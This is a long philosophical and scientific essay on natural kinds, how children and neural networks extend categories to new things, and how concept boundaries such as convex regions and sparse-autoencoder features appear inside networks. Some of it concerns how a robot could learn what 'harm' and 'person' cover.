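Richard Boyd kept species as kinds but dropped the requirement that all their members share some property. He held that the members of a kind have a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. He called this a homeostatic property cluster. Human height is an example. Very few people are taller than 2.5 metres, because children inherit their height from their parents and extreme height usually comes with serious illness. A mutation can still produce someone taller, and that person is still human.

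Boyd's account explains why observing half a dozen seals is enough to generalize about seals. Seals interbreed and descend from common ancestors, so what is true of several seals is likely to be true of the next. "Grue" is not a natural kind on this account, because no mechanism connects the colour of an emerald with the date on which someone first sees it. The account also allows people to correct a category without abandoning it. Khalidi describes how zoologists introduced "vertebrate" for animals with a backbone, later defined the group by common descent, and now include some animals without one.

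Critics have attacked Boyd's account over species, his best example. Marc Ereshefsky argues that the account groups organisms by similarity, whereas biologists classify them to record their history. When similarity and descent would group organisms differently, most biologists follow descent. Khalidi replies that not all do, since some recognize a new species when a population has changed enough, even if its lineage has not split.

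Carl Craver raised a different difficulty. Someone has to decide when two mechanisms count as the same and where a mechanism ends. Those decisions depend partly on what the researcher wants to explain, so kinds are again partly a matter of convention. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, responds by dropping the requirement that a mechanism hold the cluster together. For Slater, the cluster only needs to be stable, because stability makes it useful for prediction. This account is easier to apply, but it can no longer explain why a cluster should stay stable when circumstances change.

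Boyd's kinds are real structure that a learner can discover, but their boundaries are blurred. When two populations have nearly stopped interbreeding, for example, there may be no fact about whether they are one species or two.

### Many good ways to sort

John Dupré, who calls his view promiscuous realism, denies that natural kinds form a single system, even one with blurred boundaries. He argues that living things resemble one another in countless ways that cut across each other, and that people with different interests pick out different resemblances, all of them real. Gardeners call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", while botanists place neither in the lily genus. Biologists also disagree about what a species is. Defining a species as a group whose members interbreed excludes organisms that reproduce asexually, while defining it by common descent includes them.

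Dupré once held that people could legitimately classify whales as fish. He later withdrew this claim, "regrettably", because almost everyone in our culture now agrees not to call them fish. Khalidi thinks this is the wrong reason. Ordinary people followed the biologists because both wanted to understand the animals. Whales have no gills and give birth to live young, so we can predict more about them by grouping them with mammals. In a United Nations fisheries glossary, by contrast, "fish" covers molluscs, crustaceans and anything else that people harvest from water. The category is useful for regulating trade, but there is nothing further to discover about its members as a group.

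Khalidi concludes that many systems of kinds can be correct, but only if people use them to find things out, and not just for taste or convenience. The category "aquarium fish" includes lionfish and excludes cod because of what people like to look at. Dupré answers that the pursuit of knowledge is not fundamentally different from other purposes. Even if Dupré is right, Khalidi's distinction provides a practical way to test a category, by checking whether people can use membership to predict anything beyond the features they used to sort the members. The scientific category of fish passes this test, even though lungfish breathe air, bluefin tuna are warm-blooded, and no single branch of the evolutionary tree contains all fish and nothing else.

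Statisticians have a version of this dispute about programs that sort data into clusters. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2018) argues that no method finds the true clusters in general, because researchers want clusters for different purposes. For example, a common method called k-means penalizes large differences within a cluster, so it is a bad choice for finding species, whose members can differ greatly. Real categories also may not appear as clusters. Men and women may give similar answers to an attitude survey, in which case a program given only the answers would not separate them. Hennig thinks people have to decide what counts as a good grouping, but allows that some distinctions seem unavoidable when people study the world.

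### Kinds that respond to being classified

People, unlike emeralds, can change in response to how they are classified. Ian Hacking called groupings of this sort interactive kinds, and one of his examples was people with multiple personality disorder. Once doctors have the category, they look for patients who fit it. Some patients learn how people with the disorder are supposed to behave and come to behave that way, which may lead doctors to revise the description. Similarly, a false rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail.

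Critics can reply that classifying things other than people can also change them. Breeders classify dogs and then mate them to suit the classification, yet dogs are no less real a kind. Hacking would reply that the dogs change without learning what breeders call them. The difference matters for a learner. Breeding may change the dogs it has to classify slowly, over generations, but a diagnosis that patients read about can change them within a few years, and the learner's own classifications can contribute if patients read those.

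Hacking did not conclude that all such categories are inventions. He compared two categories that people had introduced, child abuse and satanic ritual abuse. Paediatricians in Denver began to discuss child abuse in 1961, and investigators found children who had been abused. In Britain in the 1990s, investigators examined reports of satanic ritual abuse and found no evidence for any of them.

By 2007, Hacking wanted philosophers to "delete every mention of natural kinds". He thought the term covered too many different things, and that it was better to say a grouping is relevant for some purpose. In *Natural Kinds* (2007), he stresses that facts about nature may be what makes a grouping relevant, so he is not claiming that all groupings are equally good. Stijn Conix and Pei-Shan Chi replied in 2021 that the notion still helps philosophers study what makes a classification more than arbitrary.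 *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) looks for a middle position that follows what scientists do but still allows that some classifications are better than others.

### Harm and persons

The categories in the robot's instructions fit most of these accounts poorly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts useful categories such as "dog" and "water" with arbitrary ones such as "things to take from one's home during a fire". Keepsakes are nearly the same category as the latter. They have no common chemistry or ancestry, and knowing that something is a keepsake tells a stranger little about it except that someone is attached to it. But the robot can still be wrong about what counts as a keepsake, because whether the bus ticket is one is a fact about the resident. The category therefore has a correct boundary even though it isn't a natural kind.

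"Person" seems more promising, because human beings are a biological species. But a rule that covered exactly the members of that species could still cover the wrong set of creatures. Michael Dummett remarked that creatures exactly like men who sprang from dragons' teeth would not be men, since they would not descend from human ancestors. A biologist could accept that, but someone who had ordered a robot not to harm people would hardly accept it as a reason for the robot to harm these creatures, who would talk, suffer and have plans like anyone else. The natural kind "human being" and the category that the rule is meant to protect may therefore have different members, and the robot could not find out which one to follow by learning more biology.

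Some philosophers defend the view that harm is a natural kind, or close to one. In 1988, Boyd proposed that moral goodness is a homeostatic cluster, made up of human goods such as friendship, health and freedom that tend to support one another. Harm could then be whatever damages the cluster. Hunger, fear and injury tend to lead to one another, so a learner that knows several harms could predict others. But a slander, a burn and a shredded letter share no obvious mechanism. Harm may be more like the common cold, which Khalidi counts as a useful category but not a single disease, because many unrelated viruses cause it.

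Moral words may also work differently from "water". In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "wrong" to guide their conduct as people here do. On Earth, the actions people call wrong are mostly those with bad consequences, and on Moral Twin Earth they are mostly those that break certain duties. If "wrong" worked like "water", it would refer to different things on the two planets, and people from the two planets who argued about a case would only seem to disagree. Most readers judge that they would really disagree. So discovering which property lies behind a community's moral judgments would not be enough for a learner to discover what is wrong.

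Another objection, which Pablo Stafforini quotes in *natural kinds*, concerns a brain in a vat whose perceptions are all false. It could know almost nothing about gold or tigers, but it does not seem as disadvantaged in acquiring moral wisdom. The objection is more convincing for general principles than for judgments about what causes harm. The brain might work out that cruelty is wrong, but learning that chocolate poisons dogs requires observing dogs.

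"Harm" thus combines facts a learner can discover with judgments about what matters, and the judgments can change. The doctors in Denver were concerned with small children whose parents beat them. In Hacking's history, "child abuse" later came to include sexual abuse, and the new boundary became part of the law and the training of social workers. A system that had learned the boundary of the early 1960s perfectly would leave out many of the children the rule now protects.

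## How children and neural networks extend a category to new things

Even if some kinds have natural boundaries, a learner meets only a few members of each and has to decide what else belongs with them. A two-year-old who hears an adult call one strange gadget a "dax" will call certain other gadgets daxes without being told which ones qualify. The child might go by shape, by material, or by something hidden inside the gadget. A neural network can also generalize in any of these ways, and many networks have generalized differently from children.

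### Categories in the brain at two months

In looking-time studies, infants don't separate animals from inanimate objects until about ten months. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, looked for earlier signs in brain activity. They showed awake infants in an MRI scanner pictures that grew larger to hold their attention. There were three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, crabs, rubber ducks, towels, trees and shopping carts. After discarding scans with too much head movement, they had data from 101 two-month-olds, 44 infants who came back at nine months, and 17 adults.

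For each pair of pictures, O'Doherty and colleagues measured how similar the patterns of activity in a brain region were. They then compared the resulting table of similarities with the table that a hypothesis predicts. If a region separates animate from inanimate things, for example, its response to a cat should be more like its response to a crab than to a towel. They measured the agreement between the tables as a correlation, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Since animals might also share simple visual features, the researchers statistically removed the effects of size, elongation, colour and compactness.

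In the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognize objects, the remaining correlation with the animate-inanimate division was 0.198 at two months, 0.552 at nine months and 0.657 in adults. Pictures from the same category also produced more similar activity than pictures from different categories. But at every age, the region's responses to rubber ducks grouped with its responses to animals, and the researchers counted the ducks as animate, which may have raised the correlations a little. So even in adults, this division partly reflects whether something looks like an animal rather than whether it is alive.

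A region on the side of the brain develops later than the ventral region, although it comes earlier in the usual order of visual processing. In adults, this lateral region responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones. When the researchers compared the average tables from two halves of a group, the agreement in this region was 0.032 at two months, 0.301 at nine months and 0.957 in adults. Noise is unlikely to explain the low agreement in infants, because the scanner's signal in this region was about as good as in other visual areas. Each infant could still have its own consistent pattern. O'Doherty mentions this possibility in The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, but the study did not examine it. Categories appear in the ventral region before the lateral one has matured, so the brain doesn't seem to build them strictly from simpler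 stages to more complex ones.

O'Doherty and colleagues also made similarity tables for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Tables from trained versions of the network, including one trained without labels, matched the infants' tables better than those from an untrained version. The tables from the infants' ventral region best matched those from the network's later layers. Categories like these can therefore be learned from images alone, but this doesn't show that infants learned them, because two-month-olds have blurry vision and little experience. The researchers suggest that infants may be born partly prepared to separate categories and then refine them through experience.

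The match with AlexNet is also weaker evidence of a shared method than it seems. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that a network can predict brain activity well while having little in common with biological vision. For example, if one system separated trees from towels by their outlines and another by their surfaces, the two would produce similar tables.

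### Why these infants might still not count two toys

The imaging study suggests that infants can register differences like that between a duck and a ball by two months, but it does not test whether they use them to count objects. Its results therefore need not conflict with Xu and Carey's finding that ten-month-olds did not expect two toys after seeing a duck and a ball. The duck and the ball would produce different brain activity whether the infant took them for two toys or for one that had changed. In The Transmitter, O'Doherty asks a related question about the infants and cats: "do they know what that is, what it means?"

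The imaging results also describe groups of infants better than any single infant. In the ventral region at two months, the average correlations between different infants' activity patterns stayed within about 0.008 of zero. The researchers could see the categories only by averaging over thousands of pairs of scans. An infant with a signal this faint may not be able to rely on it when a toy disappears behind a screen.

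### Why children extend names by shape

By the age of two, children have a strong preference for extending the names of solid objects by shape, which psychologists call the shape bias. If a child sees an unfamiliar solid object and hears it called a dax, the child will extend the name to objects of the same shape, even if they differ greatly in colour and material. If the new thing is a nonsolid substance, such as a paste, children of two and a half often extend its name by material instead.

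One explanation is that children already distinguish objects from substances before they learn the words, and apply the distinction to names. In *From the Lexicon to Expectations About Kinds*, Colunga and Smith (2005) argue that children learn the bias from the nouns they already know. They draw on a study of 312 nouns common in the vocabularies of English-speaking 30-month-olds. Adults judged whether the things each noun names are solid, and whether they are alike in shape, colour or material. Many of the nouns name solid things that share a shape. Far fewer name nonsolid things, and those tend to be alike in material. A child who has learned "cup", "spoon" and "ball" could pick up this pattern and expect the name of a new solid thing to apply to other things of the same shape.

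To test whether the pattern is enough, Colunga and Smith trained small neural networks on vocabularies modelled on children's. The networks came to treat new solid and nonsolid things differently, as children do. They also reproduced the behaviour of children learning Japanese. Japanese doesn't mark the difference between countable things and masses as English does with "a cup" and "some water". At two and a half, Japanese-speaking children sometimes extend the name of a simply shaped solid to things made of the same material, while English-speaking children extend it to things of the same shape.

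The simulations show that a learner can acquire the bias from correlations, but not that children do. The bias becomes clear only after children know some nouns, and is stronger in children who know more. This supports the learned account, but it could also mean that children who attend to shape learn nouns faster. Children also don't reliably favour shape when an experimenter asks them to group objects without naming them, which suggests that the bias is specific to names. As evidence against the learned account, eight-month-olds keep track of the number of solid things but not of nonsolid ones, long before they know many words. Colunga and Smith accept that infants notice solidity early. In their account, children learn from words which property to go by when they extend the name of a solid or nonsolid thing.

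### Classifiers that went by texture

Networks that learn names for photographs can acquire a different bias. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments from 2018 on image classifiers of that period. When a picture showed a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, the networks classified it by its surface. Scrambling the parts of a silhouette made it hard for people to recognize but hardly affected the networks. When the outline had a serrated edge, people still recognized the object but the networks didn't. Networks trained to tell squares from circles classified a square as a circle if its sides were made of small curves.

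These classifiers were convolutional networks, which begin by applying many filters that each cover a small part of the image. A patch of fur or brickwork is often enough to identify the object in a photograph, so such a network can classify accurately without representing the object's whole shape.

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and others introduced what became the standard test. A program repaints one object with the texture of another, so that a picture might show the shape of a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. If $n_s$ is the number of pictures that the network classifies by shape and $n_t$ the number that it classifies by texture, then

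$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People score about 0.96, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, leaned towards texture.

How much a network relies on texture depends heavily on its training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly classify pictures of this sort by texture, while networks that also receive guidance from language rely much more on shape. Language may help a network for the reason Colunga and Smith give for children, that things with the same name tend to have similar shapes, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

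### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The score ignores pictures that a network classifies by neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets 0.8, the same as one that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A network can therefore raise its score by getting worse at recognizing textures, even if it gets no better at recognizing shapes.

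The score also depends on which answers the researcher allows. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, but the test covers only 16 broad classes, and the usual procedure ignores the network's other answers. If its first choice for a picture is "rabbit", which isn't an allowed class, the researcher may record its second choice, "cat", as a success. Kim and colleagues found that when every label counted, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified the shape in 4% of the standard pictures and the texture in 21%. With restricted labels, the figures for the same networks and pictures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 0.16 with every label and 0.40 with restricted labels.

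Some of the pictures are unclear. When Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the textures, their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers made a new set with separate pictures for shape and texture, and convolutional networks recognized 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. Since the shapes and textures came from different classes of object, this doesn't prove that the networks generally recognize texture more easily.

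A network that recognizes a wolf by its shape might be detecting parts such as the ear and snout, wherever they are in the picture, or the way the parts fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) separated these two abilities in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it identifies both pictures. With nine possible classes, random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

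Two networks with similar designs and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet scored very differently on this test. The one trained on labelled photographs identified 23.61% of the pairs, while SigLIP, trained to match images with captions, identified 77.78%. A version of DINOv2, the model that groups patches of an object without slots, identified 61.11%. The best of the 86 networks approached human scores. Training a network on pictures with altered textures, which greatly raises its shape bias, made little or no difference to its score on this test. Across all the networks, the correlation between shape bias and this score was 0.64.

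Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information at particular layers of DINOv2. Recognition of the pairs fell sharply when each patch could use only its near neighbours, most of all in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could use only more distant patches. This is compatible with Singal's finding that probes on DINOv2 have trouble linking distant patches of one object, because a network can use a leg and an ear that are far apart to recognize a wolf without recording that they belong to the same wolf. Recording this would matter much more in a picture of two wolves.

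### The raccoon that looks like a skunk

Children come to judge what kind of animal something is by more than its shape or other visible features. In 1989 the psychologist Frank Keil reported what children said about a raccoon that doctors had operated on to make it look and smell like a skunk. Kindergartners, who were nearly six on average, mostly said it was now a skunk, while fourth graders, who were nearly ten, said it was still a raccoon. Children also come to treat artifacts differently from animals, accepting that a coffeepot can become a bird feeder if someone seals it up, cuts a window in it and fills it with seed.

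Younger children judge that an animal stays the same kind of animal even after a bigger change. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) reviews evidence that by four or five, children say that a porcupine altered to look like a cactus is still a porcupine. At that age they also expect a rabbit raised by monkeys to prefer carrots to bananas, and say that a dog without its insides could not bark. In another task, children learn one fact about a flamingo and a different fact about a bat, then say which fact is true of a blackbird that looks like the bat. If they hear that the blackbird and the flamingo are both birds, they choose the fact about the flamingo.

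Gelman calls this psychological essentialism, the belief that members of some categories share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. Children can believe this without knowing what the hidden nature is, as with Xu's essence placeholders. The belief can be false, as it is for species. Children also apply it to groups of people, where it can support stereotypes.

Essentialism can fit with the shape bias, because children may treat shape as evidence of a thing's kind and not as what makes it a member of that kind. Gelman notes that children rely on shape and other surface features when they have to decide for themselves what something is, but look past appearance once an adult has told them. A child who mistakes a bat for a bird because of its shape can then accept a correction, which would make no sense if the child thought anything with that shape was a bird.

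Vladimir Sloutsky and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that hearing two animals both called "bird" just makes them seem more alike. They taught children two invented categories, "ziblet" and "flurp", that depended on the ratio of an animal's buttons to its fingers. When the test gave no names, children generalized by overall appearance. Gelman answers that such a ratio is hard to use and unlike anything that marks real animals. When the category was clearly distinct and depended on a simple feature, children did use it. This reply weakens Sloutsky's result, but it means that children's use of hidden categories depends on how easy the task is.

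It isn't clear how much of the belief in essences is innate. Children in very different societies hold it about animals, and some infants of 13 or 14 months already give more weight to an object's deeper, causal features than to its surface. Experience also matters, since five- and six-year-olds who had learned a second language after the age of three were less likely than other children to say that an animal's sounds and physical traits come from its birth parents. Gelman proposes that general abilities produce essentialism, and that children then apply it to the categories that seem to fit. Names help children identify those categories. Food may be a special case. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026) tested 189 children and adults on transformed items, and they judged foods differently from both natural kinds and artifacts.

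### The same judgments in language and vision models

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) reproduces answers that language models gave to Keil's questions. In one response, the raccoon is still a raccoon because of its "genetic makeup", but the coffeepot has become a bird feeder. Older children and adults answer the same way. In another response, the animal is both a skunk and a raccoon. The answers that match people's are weak evidence, because Keil's stories and discussions of them are common in the text used to train such models.

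Zhang, She and colleagues (2023), in *You are what you're for*, gave similar stories to GPT-3 and BLOOM, two early language models, and varied what a thing looked like, what it was made of and what it was for. Purpose affected the models' answers most. Studies of people have found something similar. When a bee is altered to look like a spider, people tend to call it a bee if it still does what bees are for, such as pollinating flowers, and a spider if it now spins webs to catch insects. So people's idea of a thing's hidden nature may depend as much on purpose as on inner material, and a model trained on their writing could learn to rely on either.

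Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, used invented names to test three newer models that also take in images, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They presented a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked which name fit a yellow cube. The models generally favoured shape over colour, and in this task they did so more strongly when they saw pictures than when they read descriptions. With descriptions, they also leaned towards whichever feature came first, so changing "green cube" to "cube that is green" could change which category a model chose.

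In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) made a harder test with 90 objects. Some were familiar, such as a chair renamed a "blomwich". Others were hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, or were unlike anything real. The researchers altered each object in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts, bending its shape or changing its texture. They then asked 30 people and five vision-language models to rate, from 1 to 7, whether the original and the altered version could share the name.

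People and models both gave lower ratings when parts or overall shape changed than when colour did. But the models kept extending the name after people had stopped. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models were still between 4 and 6. The models' higher ratings may partly reflect a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, two completely different objects, it still gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases. All five models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

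By the last step, people also rated the wholly novel objects about two points lower than the familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly depended on familiarity. Tür and colleagues think this fits essentialism, the idea that kinds have hidden natures. On their account, people may believe that a known kind survives changes to its surface, whereas models mostly track visual similarity. Another possible explanation is that people know much more about how a chair can vary, because they have seen many broken and unusual chairs but have seen a novel object only once. Essentialism also applies much better to the familiar animals, such as moose and rabbits, than to familiar artifacts such as wallets and clocks.

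The test can't separate these explanations because it gives people and models only pictures. Keil's stories describe what happened to the raccoon, so a child can weigh its past against how it looks now. Neither Tür and colleagues nor Allen and colleagues gave a model information about an object's origin or insides that conflicted with its appearance. Their results show that these models give shape a good deal of weight, but a learner that used only shape would apply "person" more readily to a shop mannequin than to someone curled up under a blanket.

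## What a concept's boundary looks like inside a network

When a network classifies a shop mannequin as a person, the mannequin's representation lies on the wrong side of a boundary. Researchers can find such mistakes one picture at a time by looking only at the network's answers. If they could locate the boundary among the network's representations, they could check what else lies on the wrong side of it, but they disagree about what to look for.

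### Units, directions and regions

Suppose a network represents each item as a list of numbers $h$. A single number in the list, called a unit, might stand for a concept. For example, unit 412 might be high for rabbits and low for everything else. The concept might instead correspond to a direction $w$, which mixes many of the numbers in fixed proportions. Or it might correspond to a region $C$ in the space of possible lists, so that an item falls under the concept if its $h$ lies in $C$.

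| Picture | The concept applies when | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | $h_i > b$ | a flat wall at right angles to one axis |
| Direction | $w \cdot h > b$ | a flat wall at any angle |
| Region | $h \in C$ | a surface that can curve or close on all sides |

A direction ranks items from less to more rabbit-like, so it gives a boundary only once someone chooses the threshold $b$. The ranking also has no upper limit, so a representation far enough along the rabbit direction counts as more rabbit-like than any actual rabbit. If the concept were a closed region instead, a representation that far out would fall outside it.

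The pictures also predict different results when researchers intervene on the network. If a single unit holds the concept, removing that unit should remove the concept. If a direction holds it, pushing a representation further in that direction should keep strengthening the concept. If a region holds it, pushing a representation toward the region should strengthen the concept only until the representation is inside, and pushing it out the other side should undo the effect.

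### The case against single units

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part's activity must correlate with the presence of the concept, and an intervention that removes or changes the part must affect how the network uses the concept.

Much of the evidence that single units detect concepts comes from network dissection, which Bau and others introduced in 2017. They compared the area of an image where a unit was most active with the area that people had marked as a concept, such as a wheel. The score is the overlap divided by the total area that the two cover. Freiesleben points out that even the best examples scored only 0.30, and that Bau and others set the threshold for calling a unit a detector at 0.04. If the two areas are the same size, a score of 0.30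 means that slightly less than half of each overlaps the other, and 0.04 means that about 8% does. In ResNet, which Bau and others considered the most interpretable network, few units passed even the 0.04 threshold, and up to 37 units matched "airplane".

Removing units had little effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy on individual classes fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that single units don't represent concepts. It is weaker evidence against groups of units representing them, because a network with 37 airplane units could lose one and still recognize airplanes. Leavitt and Morcos penalized networks during training for having units that respond selectively to one class, and found that the networks could become more accurate.

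Networks may still have human concepts, since a concept could be spread over many units. Freiesleben cites a method by Been Kim and others that uses examples of a concept to find a direction for it in the network's activations, then tests whether a small step in that direction changes the network's predictions. The method showed that one classifier associated aprons with women. As with other probes, the direction may represent something that only accompanies the concept in the examples, such as the color orange in pictures of basketballs.

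### Why concepts might be convex

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed the best-known version of the region picture. In his theory of conceptual spaces, each dimension is a quality that matters to people, such as hue or pitch, and related dimensions form domains such as colour and sound. He proposed that natural concepts occupy convex regions. A region $S$ is convex if, for any two points $x$ and $y$ in it, every point

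$$z(t) = t\,x + (1-t)\,y, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

on the straight line between them is also in $S$. Whatever lies between two reds is then also red.

Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, give two of Gärdenfors's reasons, which are experimental evidence about how people divide up colours and the fact that convex regions are easy to learn. A learner who has seen two members of a convex category can safely include everything in between. Convex regions also result from a simple way of categorizing, in which a learner remembers one typical example, or prototype, of each category and assigns new items to the nearest. An item $x$ is nearer to prototype $p$ than to prototype $q$ when

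$$\lVert x-p\rVert^2 < \lVert x-q\rVert^2, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad 2x\cdot(q-p) < \lVert q\rVert^2 - \lVert p\rVert^2 .$$

The $\lVert x\rVert^2$ terms cancel, so the boundary between the two categories is flat. With more prototypes, each category is the overlap of several regions, each with a single flat boundary. These regions are convex, so the category is convex too.

Psychologists have some evidence for this. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2021) describes a study in which 62 people rated how similar 60 line drawings looked. The researchers placed the drawings in a space so that distances matched the ratings. Visually coherent categories, such as birds, formed small convex regions that did not overlap. But we would expect drawings that look alike to cluster in a space built from ratings of how alike they look.

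Real concepts also have doubtful cases. Tull and colleagues therefore let an item's membership $C(z)$ take any value from 0 to 1, and replace convexity with the requirement that

$$C(p z + (1-p) z') \ge C(z)^p\, C(z')^{1-p}, \qquad 0 \le p \le 1.$$

If one item fits "cup" to degree 0.9 and another to degree 0.4, an item halfway between them must fit to at least $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. Membership can fade towards the edge of the concept, but it can't drop in the middle and rise again.

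Convexity seems to exclude Goodman's "grue". Suppose one axis is colour and the other is the date on which someone first observes a thing. A green emerald first seen in 2020 and a blue one first seen in 2050 are both grue, but the turquoise one halfway between them, first seen in 2035, isn't. Goodman could reply that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would use a different colour axis, on which "green" would be split in two. So a concept is convex only relative to a space. A theorist of human concepts has to argue for one space over another, whereas researchers studying a trained network can measure distances in the space that training produced.

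The resident's keepsakes would not form a convex region in a space of appearances, because something that looks halfway between a letter and her mother's cup need not be a keepsake. They could form one only if the space also represented what matters to her about them.

### Measuring convexity in trained networks

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured convexity in five networks. Each network was first trained without human labels. The researchers then either trained only a simple classifier on top of it or fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the network itself further on a labelled task. They assigned each item to the class the network predicted, even if the prediction was wrong.

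In their first test, the researchers take two photographs that the network classifies as cups and find each one's representation at some layer. They compute ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two representations and feed each point through the remaining layers. If the network classifies eight of the ten as cups, the pair scores 80%.

The second test links each item's representation to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest chain of links between two cups. The score is the share of intermediate items that the network also classifies as cups. It is 100% if the two cups are direct neighbours and 0% if no chain connects them. A crescent-shaped region would score badly on the first test, because a straight line between its tips leaves the region, but it could score well on the second.

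At the last layer, the straight-line score is always 100%, because each class's score there is a linear function of the representation. If "cup" has the highest score at both ends of a line, it has the highest score everywhere along it. Only the straight-line scores at earlier layers can therefore provide evidence about what the network learned. The table gives some of the results, along with the path score that random labels would produce.

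| What the network sorts | Classes | Path score with random labels | Measured convexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.13% | lower than in the other domains, higher after fine-tuning |
| Wrist movements, by activity | 4 | 25.05% | straight-line score rises from about 80% at the first layer to 100% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9.15% | generally rises through the layers, higher after fine-tuning |
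| Online posts, by topic | 20 | 5.13% | before fine-tuning, path score stays about level and straight-line score rises sharply in the later layers |
| Blood cells | 8 | 12.74% | path score levels off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after |

Every score was well above the random level, but that level is easy to exceed. Random labels scatter each class over the whole space, so any class whose members are somewhat alike will score higher. The differences between domains also mean little, since the scores depend on the number of classes and items. The effect of fine-tuning is more informative because the classes are the same before and after. Some path scores stayed below 100% even at the last layer. Tětková and colleagues suggest that a class can consist of separate clumps, and that the shortest path between two clumps may cross another class.

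The straight-line test intervenes on the network's representations, so it shows how the later layers would treat points between the representations of two cups. But many of those points may be unlike anything a real photograph produces. The path test uses only real items, but it only describes where their representations lie.

Tětková and colleagues also found that the more convex a class was before fine-tuning, the better the network tended to recognize it afterwards. This is only a correlation, and a weak one: 0.22 for path scores and 0.24 for straight-line scores, so convexity accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variation in recognition between classes. Some classes may look distinctive, which would make them both more convex and easier to recognize. The 2023 correlations don't support the stronger claim in *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an article from the researchers' university,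 that a model will learn a task better the more convex its regions are. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports another correlation, between convexity in vision transformers and agreement with human behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders

Tětková and colleagues chose the classes in advance. Other researchers want to discover which concepts a network uses, and most of them start from directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each representation is a sum of a few concept directions. This can be written as $h = zD$, where the rows of $D$ are the directions and $z$ contains their strengths, almost all of which are zero. The hypothesis also requires that there be far more directions than dimensions and that any two directions be nearly perpendicular. A space of 768 dimensions has room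 for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It is a small network that rewrites a representation $x$ as a list of feature strengths $f$ and then rebuilds the representation from the list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

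The function $\sigma$ prevents negative strengths, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

sometimes with an extra term that puts unused features back to work. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt representation. The second penalizes lists that use too many features, for example by adding up all the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a feature is active and give it a name.

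In the simplest version, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary and zero on the other. The method would produce flat boundaries even if the boundaries of the network's own concepts had another shape.

### How "short" lost its S

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested these features on a concept with an exact boundary, the first letter of a word. In one of the published sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, a feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of S-words that activate it with the share of its activations that are on S-words. The feature was active on most S-words but not on "short", which instead activated a feature for forms of that word.

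The penalty on long lists explains the gap. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one. A person would describe the word "short" with both features, each at strength 1. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, this description has a penalty of 2. If training turns the "short" feature until it points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, rebuilds the same representation, and the penalty falls to 1.41. This reduction depends on keeping "starts with S" at zero for this word, so training also tilts the boundary of "starts with S" until "short" falls outside it. The list loses no information, because the "short" feature responds only to forms of that word, and they all start with S.

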